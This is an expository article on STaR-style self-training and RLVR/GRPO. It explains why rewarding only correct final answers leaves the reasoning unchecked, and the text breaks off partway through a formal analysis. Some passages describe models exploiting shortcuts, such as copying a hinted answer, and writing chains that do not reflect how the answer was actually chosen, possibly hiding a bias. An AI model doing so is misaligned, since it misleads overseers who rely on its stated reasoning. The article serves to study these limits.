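# Bootstrapped self-improvement: what training a model on its own correct answers can and cannot guarantee about its reasoning

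## The basic loop: generate, check the answer, retrain

Bootstrapped self-improvement is a family of methods for training a language model on text it has written itself. In the simplest version, the model attempts a large set of problems, a program discards the attempts whose final answer is wrong, and the developers retrain the model on the rest. The retrained model then attempts the problems again. People write out only a handful of example solutions, and nobody reads the model's reasoning. The method became well known in 2022 through the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR). Much of the reinforcement learning behind models that reason at length before answering now uses the same signal, whether the final answer is right. Training on this signal raises accuracy, sometimes by a great deal, but it may not produce trustworthy reasoning, because only the final answer is checked.

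A language model is a neural network that takes the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It writes by picking one token after another. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. *Fine-tuning* continues that training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which makes the model more likely to write text like them.

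The steps a model writes before its final answer make up its *chain of thought*, or chain for short; some papers, STaR's among them, call it a rationale. Chains can make the difference between failure and success. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, give a small example:

$$\frac{(x^2-1)(x+1)}{x^3-x}-\frac{1}{x}\quad\text{at } x=\pi$$

The expression simplifies to 1 for any $x$ that doesn't make a denominator zero. GPT-4o and Claude never got it right when they had to answer immediately. When told to think step by step, a model can factor the numerator, cancel the common terms and arrive at 1. Xiang and colleagues favour the explanation that each written step gives the network more computation to use on the answer.

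Teaching a model to write good chains used to mean paying people to write thousands of them. Final answers are much cheaper to get. School textbooks, for example, print them at the back. An *answer key* is a set of known right answers supplied from outside the model, and an *answer check* is a test that compares only the final answer with the key. The loop uses an answer key and a model that is already somewhat capable to produce a large collection of chains.

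### STaR, line by line

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, started from GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters. That was small even then. The procedure, leaving out one refinement for the moment, runs as follows:

1. Someone writes about ten worked examples, each with a problem, a chain and an answer.
2. The examples go into the prompt ahead of a training problem. The model continues in the same style, so it writes a chain and then an answer. This happens for every problem in the training batch.
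3. A program compares each answer with the key. If they match, it keeps the problem, the chain and the answer together. If they don't, it discards the attempt.
4. The developers fine-tune the original model on the kept attempts.
5. The fine-tuned model takes over at step 2, and the cycle repeats until accuracy stops rising.

In symbols, let $M$ be the base model (the model as it stands before the loop starts), $x_i$ a problem and $y_i$ its answer in the key. In round $n$ the current model $M_{n-1}$ writes a chain $\hat r_i$ and an answer $\hat y_i$. Then

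$$D_n=\{(x_i,\hat r_i,y_i):\hat y_i=y_i\},\qquad M_n=\mathrm{train}(M,D_n).$$

The $M$ inside "train" has no subscript because each round retrains the base model on the improved data. Zelikman and colleagues started over each time to avoid overfitting (fitting the training examples so closely that performance on new problems suffers). Later work differs on this choice. Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025) found in *AdaSTaR* that continuing from the latest model instead raised average accuracy from 73.6% to 79.0% and used less computation.

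STaR makes only one unaided attempt at each problem per round, taking the most probable token at nearly every step. The chains it keeps are therefore ones in which the model was already fairly confident.

The whole loop depends on step 3, which assumes that chains ending in a right answer are of better quality than chains ending in a wrong one. Zelikman and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. It is plausible on average, but it does not hold for every chain. Their appendix includes right answers whose chains do little more than restate the question.

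### Rationalization

The loop as described trains the model only on problems it has solved. It can help with the rest only indirectly, through whatever carries over from the solved ones. Once the model stops solving new problems, the next training set is much like the last one and the gains stop.

Zelikman and colleagues added a step called *rationalization* for problems the model failed. They put the right answer into the prompt as a hint, for example by writing "CORRECT" beside the right option in a multiple-choice question. The model then writes a chain of reasoning, and the program keeps the chain if it ends in that answer. The program then removes the hint, so the training example reads as though the model had reached the answer unaided.

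The ordinary step samples a chain $r$ from $p(r\mid x)$, the distribution of chains the model would write given the problem $x$. The hinted step samples from $p(r\mid x,y)$, where the model is also given the answer $y$. Chains that reach the right answer are far easier to find in the second distribution because the model can work backward from the answer.

The effect is clearest in digit-by-digit addition. Before fine-tuning, GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right, even with worked examples in the prompt. Without rationalization, the model stayed poor at $n$-digit sums until it had become good at $(n-1)$-digit sums. With rationalization, two-digit accuracy jumped to 32% after one round of fine-tuning, and accuracy improved on several lengths at the same time. When Zelikman and colleagues later added longer sums to the training, the model also solved many nine- and ten-digit sums,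 lengths that had not yet appeared in its training data.

Rationalization barely improved results on grade-school word problems in 2022, perhaps because rationalized chains covered only about 1% of the training problems. Koh and colleagues switched it off for their mathematical datasets because it made results meaningfully worse. Several later versions of the loop drop the hints and draw more attempts per problem instead. Rationalization also fits awkwardly with what the loop is supposed to teach. The model writes the chain to justify an answer it has been given, and is then trained on that chain as if it were a derivation.

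### The results, then and since

STaR reached 89.5% overall accuracy on addition after 16 rounds. The same base model reached 76.3% when trained on 10,000 sums with answers but no reasoning chains. The other two tests used ordinary language. CommonsenseQA has five-way multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, and GSM8K has grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps.

| GPT-J, accuracy | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
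|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned on answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 10.7% |

The comparison with GPT-3 drew attention because GPT-3 is about 30 times larger and scored 73.0% on CommonsenseQA after fine-tuning on answers alone. The loop also used less of the data than direct fine-tuning did. Without rationalization, it trained on about 70% of the CommonsenseQA training questions and a quarter of the GSM8K problems, since the model never produced a chain that reached the correct answer for the rest.

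The reported figures are probably a little high, because Zelikman and colleagues ran the loop until it levelled off and reported the best results, and for CommonsenseQA they measured on the development set. In the reported runs, they also kept the worked examples in the prompt during fine-tuning as well as sampling, and much of the CommonsenseQA gain depended on this. When they left the examples out of fine-tuning, the loop without rationalization scored 60.9%, barely above the 60.0% for direct fine-tuning, though with rationalization it still reached 69.9%.

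The original GSM8K scores are low by present standards, more because of the base model than the method. Koh and colleagues ran the original STaR procedure on Qwen 2.5 3B, a model half the size of GPT-J, and got 76.0% on GSM8K, against 61.0% for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. With Llama 3.2 3B, STaR beat ordinary fine-tuning on four of five other datasets, though on CommonsenseQA it scored only 72.2% against 71.8%, using about 120 times the computation. On the fifth, a set of adversarial inference questions, it did worse, scoring 61.0% against 64.2%. The loop therefore usually helps, but how much depends heavily on the task and the base model.

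### Conditions for the loop to work

Zelikman and colleagues name several conditions for the loop to work, including that the base model must do better than chance at the start. The loop never got started with GPT-2, an older and smaller model, even on addition. Whether the condition is met depends on both the model and the task, and it applies to newer models too. None of the versions of the loop that Koh and colleagues tried improved Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K, though the same model improved on other tasks and Qwen 2.5 3B improved on GSM8K.

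Questions with few possible answers cause a different problem, because the filter also keeps lucky guesses. Suppose a model can work out 20% of the problems and guesses blindly at the rest. On yes/no questions, the filter keeps 60% of its attempts: the 20% it worked out, plus half of the other 80%. Two thirds of the kept chains therefore come from guesses. With five options the share falls to 44%, and when the answer is a number with a thousand plausible values, it is well under 1%. Zelikman and colleagues report that yes/no settings yield many poor chains, and they leave open how to filter them. CommonsenseQA is already vulnerable, since blind guessing scores 20% and simple heuristics, such as picking the option closest in meaning to the question, reach about 30%.

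*Temperature* is the setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of tokens. At 0 the model always takes the most probable token, and at 1 it draws tokens in proportion to its own probabilities. To get more passing attempts without hints, Zelikman and colleagues tried more often at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7, and got consistently worse models. More randomness produced more right answers reached by wrong reasoning, and training on those hurt performance on new problems. On tasks where each chain has a fixed layout, the written working also became meaningless and the model stopped improving.

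### The filter is a reward of 1 or 0

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the result with a number called the reward, and adjusting the system to make high-reward behaviour more likely. Zelikman and colleagues show that STaR does nearly the same thing, even though all its training is ordinary fine-tuning.

Give each attempt a reward of 1 if its answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. The total reward the model can expect over the training set is

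$$J=\sum_i\sum_{r,y} p_M(r,y\mid x_i)\,R_i(y),$$

where the inner sum runs over every chain $r$ and answer $y$ that the model could write for problem $x_i$, and $R_i(y)$ is the reward: 1 if $y$ equals $y_i$, otherwise 0. To raise $J$, one needs its gradient, the direction in which to change the model's parameters. In each term only the probability depends on the parameters, and for any probability $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$. Substituting gives

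$$\nabla J=\sum_i\sum_{r,y} p_M(r,y\mid x_i)\,R_i(y)\,\nabla\log p_M(r,y\mid x_i).$$

This is a *policy gradient*, a standard tool of reinforcement learning. Each attempt is weighted by its probability, so attempts sampled from the model give an estimate of the sum. A wrong attempt contributes zero, as if it had been discarded, and a correct one contributes $\nabla\log p$, the direction in which fine-tuning on it would push the model. Filtering and then fine-tuning is therefore approximately policy-gradient learning with a reward of 1 or 0. STaR differs from the formula in that it picks tokens greedily instead of sampling them, takes many training steps on one batch of attempts, and restarts from the base model every round. Rationalization departs further, because its chains come from the hinted distribution.

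The formula weights the whole chain $r$ by a single number that depends only on the answer. Training therefore makes every step of a kept chain more probable, including any wrong steps.

### Taking one part away

The loop has few parts, and the gradient makes it easy to see what each of them does.

Drop the filter, so that the model trains on everything it samples. The reward is now 1 every time, and the expected gradient for any problem is

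$$\sum_{r,y} p\,\nabla\log p=\nabla\sum_{r,y} p=\nabla 1=0.$$

Without a filter, the training has no direction on average, although sampling noise still shifts the parameters randomly and greedy sampling makes the model more confident in whatever it already does. Keeping attempts by coin toss doesn't help, because it only halves an average update of zero. The filter has to correlate with quality, and a weaker correlation lowers accuracy. In the conference version of the paper, Zelikman and colleagues replaced the answer key with the majority vote of several attempts by the model, and the result was significantly worse.

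The loop also depends on variety among the attempts. Without it, they all succeed or all fail, even with the filter in place. If all fail, there is nothing to train on. If all succeed, the filter removes nothing, which is equivalent to the case above with no filter. STaR is closer to this limit than its successors because it makes a single near-greedy attempt per problem. Its attempts still vary because the model solves some problems and misses others, each round's model differs from the last, and the hints produce chains that would not otherwise appear.

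Sampling and filtering alone only collect correct answers to problems whose answers were already known. Unless the model is retrained on them, it attempts new problems exactly as before. Retraining repeatedly on fresh attempts also helps. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), on a series of mathematical models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, compares two versions of a model with 1.3 billion parameters. One trained on correct attempts sampled once from the starting model, and the other on correct attempts sampled from the model as it changed. They performed about equally early on, but the version with fresh samples later pulled clearly ahead on both benchmarks. This is to be expected, because the two sources of data hardly differ until the model has moved away from its starting point.

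### Expert iteration, the ancestor

The pattern predates its use on language models. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, called it *expert iteration* and applied it to Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. Their "apprentice" is a neural network that proposes moves quickly. Their "expert" is a tree search, a slow program that plays out thousands of possible continuations before choosing a move. The apprentice trains to imitate the expert's moves. The expert then uses the improved apprentice to choose which continuations to explore, which makes the expert stronger, and the cycle repeats.

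The search with guidance from the apprentice won 97% of games against the same search without it, whereas the plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56%. The final program, which began with no knowledge of strategy, defeated MoHex 1.0, a former Olympiad champion among Hex programs.

Zelikman and colleagues cite expert iteration as an inspiration but note that STaR's expert is fixed. That expert is the answer key, which does not improve from round to round. Anthony and colleagues observe that the gap between the apprentice and the improved expert limits how much each round can gain. In Hex, search keeps reopening this gap because it can find strong lines of play far from anything the apprentice would have chosen. Search also gives the apprentice a target for every position it studies. An answer key provides only one right-or-wrong label for a whole chain of reasoning, and only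 for chains the model managed to write.

### From the filter to RLVR

Since 2024, most work on this signal has been called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for the later stages of language-model training, introduced the term. Before that, reinforcement learning for language models usually relied on a reward model, a second network trained to predict which responses people prefer. RLVR keeps the same objective but replaces the reward model with a function that verifies the response, for example by comparing a number with the answer key. In the current definition, given in *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026), a rule or program assigns the reward, which is typically sparse and based on whether the final answer is correct. Rewards can be more structured when a program can verify parts of the reasoning.

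RLVR specifies where the reward comes from. How to turn rewards into parameter updates is a separate choice, and the common one is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains an additional network, often about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an attempt is likely to turn out. GRPO does without that network. It samples a group of $G$ attempts at the same problem, collects their rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and gives attempt $i$ the *advantage*

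$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The update makes attempts with positive advantage more probable and attempts with negative advantage less so, and every token of an attempt gets the same advantage. With $\rho_i$ for the ratio of an attempt's probability under the model in training to its probability under the model that sampled it, the quantity to maximize for one problem is

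$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_iA_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

The clipping limits how much one batch of attempts can change the model. The last term penalizes drifting from a reference model, and some recent work leaves it out.

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts at a problem are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, where STaR's filter would have given them 1 and 0. If only 1 of the 16 is right, it gets 3.87 and the others −0.26, so a rare success counts for much more than a routine one. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every numerator is zero and the problem contributes nothing, which is why variety matters here too. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO usually runs with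 many more attempts per prompt than older methods because it relies entirely on comparisons within the group.

GRPO does not require an answer check. *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, used a trained reward model to supply the scores. GRPO and answer checking became famous a year later, when they were used together.

### How reasoning models train today

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) applied GRPO to a large base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first fine-tuning it on human-written chains. One part of the reward was for accuracy, which was measured by checking the final answer against the key for mathematics or running test cases for code. The other part was for format, and checked that the reasoning stood between the prescribed tags. Neither part depended on the content of the reasoning. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each. After 10,400 steps, the share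 of problems solved in a single attempt on AIME 2024, a difficult American school competition, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. The chains had also grown much longer, and the model had begun to check and revise its work in them.

The sampling temperature in that run was 1, higher than the temperatures that harmed STaR's training. Neither paper isolates the reason for the difference. It is probably the far stronger base model, but GRPO may also help because it makes wrong attempts less likely, while STaR leaves them out of training.

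That model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was an experiment whose chains were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. The released model, DeepSeek-R1, went through a longer sequence: fine-tuning on a few thousand readable chains, then reinforcement learning, then a round of sampling, filtering and fine-tuning, then more reinforcement learning. The third stage is the STaR loop, run once. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) puts that stage's training set at about 800,000 samples, some unrelated to reasoning. Koh and colleagues find a similar stage in Kimi k1.5, another reasoning model of the same period.

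Other developers soon imitated DeepSeek-R1. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of replications, lists Skywork-OR1, Light-R1, DeepScaleR and Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-RL-Zero among the open models trained with GRPO on an accuracy reward, some of them with an additional reward for format or length. Researchers have since revised GRPO many times. One variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division by the standard deviation because it biases the updates. The reward has changed less. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews the variants and concludes that they still rely primarily on the final outcome. Papers from 2026 routinely use the same recipe. In May, *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) applied it, with a rule-based verifier and without the drift penalty, to models that call external tools while solving mathematical problems. In August, *SPT* (2026) used GRPO with verifiable rewards as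 the final training stage for a model with only 360 million parameters. All of this evidence comes from published recipes, so it doesn't show how much the leading companies rely on the answer check to train their closed models.

GRPO still stalls on the hard problems that rationalization was meant to help with. When none of the sampled attempts at a problem is right, they all get the same reward, which gives GRPO no signal to train on. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* describes this as a critical challenge for the whole approach. DAPO, another widely used variant, filters such problems out of the training.

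## What it means for learned reasoning to be sound

STaR's filter and the accuracy reward in RLVR both test only whether the final answer is right. People who see a right answer at the end of a page of working also tend to assume that the working is valid, that the model got the answer from it, and that the model could do the next problem too. These are separate properties, as are whether the chain convinces a reader and whether there is independent evidence for the answer. The six properties are defined below.

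- *Correct answer*: the final answer is true, whether or not it matches the key.
- *Sound chain*: each step is valid, and the steps together suffice for the answer. A step is valid if the problem states it, if it is a true fact, or if it follows from earlier steps. An attempt with a right answer and a chain that is not sound is a *false positive*.
- *Used steps*: the model reached its answer by way of the steps it wrote. Had they pointed elsewhere, the answer would have changed.
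- *General procedure*: whatever the model does to get its answers also works on new problems of the same kind. A procedure that gives right answers on the training problems for reasons that fail on others is a *shortcut*.
- *Convincing chain*: a reader accepts the answer because of the chain.
- *Certificate*: evidence that lets a third party confirm a claim without trusting the model that made it.

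A correct answer guarantees none of the other five, but a sound chain guarantees a correct answer, because valid steps from true premises cannot lead to a false conclusion. A certificate guarantees the claim it certifies, which may be only that the answer is correct.

### Cancelling the sixes

Striking out the 6 in both the numerator and denominator of 16/64 gives 1/4, which is the right answer, but the step is invalid. Cancelling removes a common factor, and 6 is not a factor of 16 or 64. The valid method is to divide both numbers by 16.

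The same false rule also gives correct results when it turns 19/95 into 1/5, 26/65 into 2/5 and 49/98 into 4/8. An answer check that accepts 4/8 for 1/2 would mark all four answers correct.

According to Weisstein, in *Anomalous Cancellation*, these are the only proper fractions with two digits above and below for which the trick works. To see why there are so few, call the digits $a$ and $c$ on top and $c$ and $b$ below. Striking out $c$ gives the right value when

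$$\frac{10a+c}{10c+b}=\frac{a}{b},\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad 9ab=c\,(10a-b).$$

For 16/64, both sides of the second equation are 36. For 12/24, the left side is 36 and the right side is 12, so the rule fails, giving 1/4 when the fraction equals 1/2. There are 360 proper fractions of this form with digits from 1 to 9, and the rule is right on about 1% of them.

That makes it a shortcut, but a tester could easily miss this if the new problems came from the wrong place. ProofWiki's *Anomalous Cancellation on 2-Digit Numbers/Examples* continues 16/64 with 166/664, 1666/6664 and so on. Striking out all the sixes always leaves 1/4, which is the correct value. Multiplying 1666 by 4 digit by digit shows why. The last 6 gives 24, which puts down a 4 and carries 2. Every other 6 gives 24 plus the carried 2, which puts down a 6 and carries 2 again. The leading 1 gives 4 plus 2, another 6. The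 other three fractions extend in the same way. A tester could draw any number of new problems from these families and never see the rule fail.

The rule works because of the way people write numbers. *Characterising Solutions of Anomalous Cancellation* (2023) ties its success to the base and the number of digits in the denominator, and Weisstein notes that in a prime base, such as 7, it works for no two-digit fraction. Dividing top and bottom by a common factor, by contrast, works in every base.

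The example also shows that steps can be used without being valid, since a pupil who cancels digits does get the answer from the steps on the page. The answer has a certificate, because anyone can multiply 16 by 4 and get 64. This confirms that 16/64 is 1/4 but does not justify the cancelling. Even a sound chain is not a certificate if it rests on a fact that the reader cannot look up, because the reader then has to trust the model for that fact. A formal proof that a program can check avoids this problem.

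Readers may also let the false step pass. In a foreword to Ekhad's *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (2017), the mathematician Doron Zeilberger retells a story from a book by Haim Shapira, who once simplified 16/64 by cancelling the 6s in front of engineering students. For more than a minute and a half, none of them commented. This is only an anecdote, and the students may have stayed silent without being convinced, but they were presumably able to spot the error.

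### Right answers from STaR's flawed chains

Language models make less tidy mistakes. Zelikman and colleagues published a set of flawed chains from CommonsenseQA that all end in the right answer and so would pass the filter. They chose these as illustrations, so the set doesn't show how common such chains are.

In one question, a singer catches his foot on a wire, and the model has to say what small thing he had. Its chain starts by stating that the answer must be something that would cause the singer to stumble, and concludes that the answer is "stumble". The conclusion follows from the opening only trivially, as any statement follows from itself. The chain is unsound because it begs the question, assuming at the start what the model was supposed to work out.

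Another question describes a squirrel running up to its home and asks what a small dog is likely to be barking up. The model writes that squirrels are not small dogs and concludes "tree". That statement is true, but it supports "basket", another of the options, equally well. A chain of reasoning can therefore fail even if every statement in it is true, which is why the definition requires the steps to be sufficient for the conclusion as well as valid.

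In a stranger case, an example of hint short-cutting, a question asks where Billy might be if he has bought coffee and is waiting for his wife to arrive from France. The model writes that the airport is a place where people can wait for flights, then answers "train station". This matches the answer key, though Zelikman and colleagues call the key's choice perhaps surprising. This reasoning came from experiments in which they left some hints in the training examples so that the model wouldn't lose the ability to rationalize. They suggest that the model had learned that the final answer always matched the hinted option.

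The steps about the airport did not produce the answer "train station". Copying the hinted option is also a clear example of a shortcut, since it is right on every problem with a hint and useless on any problem without one. The case also shows that a correct answer is different from a match with the answer key, because a model that had followed its own reasonable steps to "airport" would have failed the check.

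How well an answer check filters out incorrect reasoning depends on the task. In STaR's addition problems, Zelikman and colleagues found that incorrect working was extremely likely to produce an incorrect answer, so a correct sum was good evidence of correct working. The check is much weaker on multiple-choice questions. On the word problems of GSM8K, when the model used far fewer calculation steps than the human solution, it had typically made mistakes and still reached the right answer.

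One exception was a problem about a van carrying 180 bottles of cider, beer or a mixture of the two. The driver leaves half of each kind at the first house, and the problem asks how many bottles that house gets. The human solution works out each kind separately in seven steps, while the model divided 180 by 2. The model's chain is sound and better than the human solution, so we can't judge whether a chain is sound by how closely it resembles a human solution either.

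### Whether the model used its steps

In the airport case, a reader can see the mismatch. But a model could also pick an answer immediately and then write a flawless chain of reasoning to justify it, and a reader could not tell this from the text.

Rationalized chains are helpful here because we know the model had the answer before it wrote the reasoning. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-J wrongly answered a question about how a dog is likely to communicate with another dog. When the correct answer was marked in the prompt, it wrote that dogs bark to communicate with each other. That chain is sound by the standards of everyday questions, but the model wrote it only after being given the answer. Zelikman and colleagues remark that the model sometimes just states what the answer must be like and asserts that the marked option fits, which looks to them more like filling in a template than reasoning.

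*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini et al., 2026) makes a similar distinction between two properties and introduces a numerical measure for each. The paper calls a chain *causally important* if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and *verifiable* if the important steps are explicit and reliable enough to lead an outside checker to the same answer. Either property can occur without the other, since a model may write a detailed, checkable chain that has no causal link to its answer, or depend heavily on steps that are too vague to check. Verifiability in this sense is a weaker test than soundness, because a checker who follows the invalid digit-cancelling chain also arrives at 1/4.

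The gap between the written steps and the real process matters most when people would object to the real process. Zelikman and colleagues point out that a model could choose answers in a biased way while writing unbiased chains. They report some encouraging early examples in which the chain doesn't use a person's gender when it is irrelevant. When asked where a woman might store her sunglasses, the model writes that sunglasses are stored in purses and answers "purse". This is weak reassurance, since a model that chose "purse" because of the word "woman" could have written the same chain.

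STaR outperforms the same model fine-tuned on answers alone, so the chains probably have some effect on its answers. Any particular chain may still have none, and Zelikman and colleagues say that ensuring a chain matches the model's internal processing is difficult, if not impossible.

### What readers preferred

Zelikman and colleagues also had people compare chains for 50 CommonsenseQA questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after STaR training. Each question came with three chains: one from the model before training, one from after training, and one a person had written for an earlier dataset. Twenty crowdworkers saw ten questions each, with the chains in shuffled order, and ranked the three by how well they justified the answer.

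The readers were 30% more likely to rank the STaR chain above the one from before training, and 74% more likely to rank it above the human one. If these figures compare each preference with its opposite, the STaR chain won about 57% of the first comparisons and about 64% of the second. The study was small, with about four readers per question, and the first result was only just below the usual threshold for statistical significance ($p = 0.039$).

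Zelikman and colleagues took the model's win over human writers as a sign of how hard it is to get good explanations from people, and explicitly declined to read it as human-level reasoning. The human explanations were often very poor. One contributor explained why fungus grows in a cave by writing that rivers flow through valleys, a sentence that appears more than 400 times in a later version of the same dataset. Another explained an answer by saying that the word was the most relevant.

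The design also limits what the rankings can show about soundness. The instructions told readers to treat the given answer as correct, even where another option seemed more reasonable. Readers were judging whether a rationale supported an answer they had been told to accept, which is an easier test to pass than persuading them of the answer. A ranking also puts one rationale first even when none supports the answer. This is the case for a question about ships in a storm when the sun comes out, where the listed answer is "bottom out". The model wrote before training that ships in a storm are in the middle of the ocean, and after training that the sun is a source of energy. The human wrote that the storm was over.

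The study is reasonable evidence that readers preferred the trained model's chains. But readers can prefer a chain because it is fluent and stays on topic, and they can pass over a sound one because it is long or uses a step they don't follow.

### Right by luck

Russell (1959), in *My Philosophical Development*, gives what he calls the stock example of a true belief that isn't knowledge. A man looks at a stopped clock that he thinks is running, and it happens to show the right time. A stopped clock with a twelve-hour dial is right twice a day, and anyone who tested it only at those times would find nothing wrong with it. Testing the digit-cancelling rule on only the four fractions would likewise fail to reveal that the rule is wrong.

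Edmund Gettier's example, in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963), is harder to dismiss because the person reasons well. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. He infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, which he has never counted. His conclusion is true, his inference is valid, and he had good grounds for his premise, but the premise is false. Gettier concludes that Smith's belief is true but isn't knowledge.

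Every step in a sound chain has to be true, not just reasonable to a careful writer or reader. Otherwise Smith's argument would count as sound, and so would any chain in which a plausible mistake happens to be harmless.

Reliabilism, a family of views in the theory of knowledge, holds in its basic form that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually yields true beliefs. Reading a stopped clock fails this test, and so does cancelling digits across the 360 fractions. Smith's belief arguably passes, since trusting well-placed informants and counting coins are both fairly reliable ways to form beliefs. A generally reliable process can therefore produce an unsound argument whose conclusion is true by luck, so the argument itself still needs to be checked.

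### One chain and the model's procedure

A competent reader can often check whether a chain is sound by going through its steps, because the claim concerns only one problem $x$, one chain $r$ and one answer $y$. The claim that a model reasons soundly about fractions covers the whole distribution $p_M(r,y\mid x)$ for every $x$ in some large class of problems, most of which nobody will ever look at.

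Evidence that a model's chains are sound can be poor evidence that it has learned a general procedure, and vice versa. While GPT-J was learning addition without rationalization, writing sound chains for short sums didn't mean it could add numbers one digit longer. A program that added perfectly but printed a line of nonsense before each total would have a general procedure but no sound chains.

It can also be unclear which procedure a chain belongs to. Suppose two models both simplify 16/64 by striking out the sixes, in the same words. One strikes out any digit that appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The other does this only for the family 16/64, 166/664, 1666/6664 and divides by a common factor everywhere else. The first model is wrong on nearly every fraction where it applies its rule, and the second is always right. Philosophers call this the generality problem for reliabilism.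 A single piece of reasoning is an instance of many different procedures, some reliable and some not. Testing both models on 12/24 would tell them apart, but rereading the chain for 16/64 would not.

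## What training on correct attempts can add to a model

When an answer key exists, the filter *conditions* the model's distribution over attempts on the answer being right. Take a problem $x$ whose answer in the key is $y^*$, and let $a$ be the model's success rate on it, meaning the total probability of all the attempts that end in $y^*$. If retraining reproduced the kept attempts perfectly, the new distribution would be

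$$p_{\text{new}}(r,y\mid x)=\begin{cases}p(r,y\mid x)/a & \text{if } y=y^*,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With a success rate $a$ of 1%, filtering makes every correct attempt 100 times as probable. The proportions among correct attempts do not change. If one had a probability of 0.6% and another 0.4%, they now have 60% and 40%, regardless of which is the better argument. An attempt with probability zero stays at zero. If $a$ is zero, the filter keeps nothing.

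Real training only approximates this formula. Fine-tuning doesn't fit the kept attempts exactly, and GRPO takes many small steps in roughly this direction. More importantly, the model uses the same parameters for every problem, so training on one problem changes how it handles others. This can help on harder problems but can also do damage.

### At most one bit per attempt

The answer check has two possible outcomes, so it supplies at most one bit of information about each attempt. It supplies a full bit only if the model is right half the time. At a success rate of 1% the average is

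$$-0.01\log_2 0.01-0.99\log_2 0.99\approx 0.08\ \text{bits}.$$

Everything else in the training example comes from the model, including every reasoning step. The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run described earlier drew 512 attempts per training step for 10,400 steps, so its accuracy checks supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about two thirds of a megabyte. Rationalization gives the model more information because the hint contains the answer, but the model still has to write the reasoning steps.

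A small amount of information can still greatly change a model's behaviour if the model already produces good attempts and only needs to learn which to prefer, but it can't do much for a model that never produces them.

### Pass@k

*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled attempts at a problem has the right answer. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, then

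$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k.$$

If a model solves a problem on 1% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of 256 independent attempts is correct is $1-0.99^{256}$, or about 92%. This is of little use to someone without an answer key, who has no way to tell which attempt is right. Training on the correct attempts can make the model solve the problem reliably on a single attempt, which makes it more useful even if it has learned no new method.

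At a success rate of one in a million, pass@256 is about 0.03%. With 16 attempts per visit to the problem, as in the DeepSeek run, a correct attempt would turn up about once in 62,500 visits. At a success rate of 1%, about 15% of visits would include one. In theory the loop can amplify both success rates, but in practice it will almost never produce a correct attempt to train on at the lower rate.

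Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* that a language model's standard sampling gives every possible output some probability above zero, so "impossible" has to mean "below some small threshold". If a model fails all 256 attempts at a problem, one can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 1.2%, but the true rate may be one in 200 or one in a billion.

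Researchers usually draw $n\ge k$ attempts, count the $c$ right ones, and estimate pass@k as

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The subtracted fraction is the share of possible sets of $k$ attempts that contain no correct answer. Pass@k averaged over many problems can fall while ordinary accuracy rises. Kim and colleagues give an example with three problems. One model solves them with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.003, and another solves each with probability 0.5. The first model has higher accuracy, 60% against 50%, but its pass@256 is about 85%, while the second model's is almost exactly 100%.

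### How gains spread to harder problems

Conditioning treats each problem separately, so it can't explain why GPT-J, in the STaR runs without rationalization, mastered addition one length at a time.

Suppose a model adds numbers one column at a time and gets each column right half the time. It then solves 25% of two-digit sums but only 0.1% of ten-digit sums. If training on the short sums raises its accuracy per column to 95%, and the skill carries over to longer sums, it will solve about 60% of ten-digit sums. The loop then has enough correct attempts at long sums to train on, when before it had almost none. However, checking attempts against an answer key does not guarantee that the skill will carry over.

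Chang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *RL-STaR*, analyse the loop mathematically. They assume that every chain has the same number of steps $N$, and that each step has $M$ possible outcomes, one of them correct. The model sees only the result of the previous step, and retraining reproduces the kept attempts exactly. They measure the model's skill at step $n$ by a number $\delta_n$ between 0 and 1, where the chance of taking the correct step is

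$$\frac{1+(M-1)\delta_n}{M}.$$

At $\delta_n=0$ the model is guessing, and as $\delta_n$ approaches 1 it is nearly always right. Its mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong outcomes.

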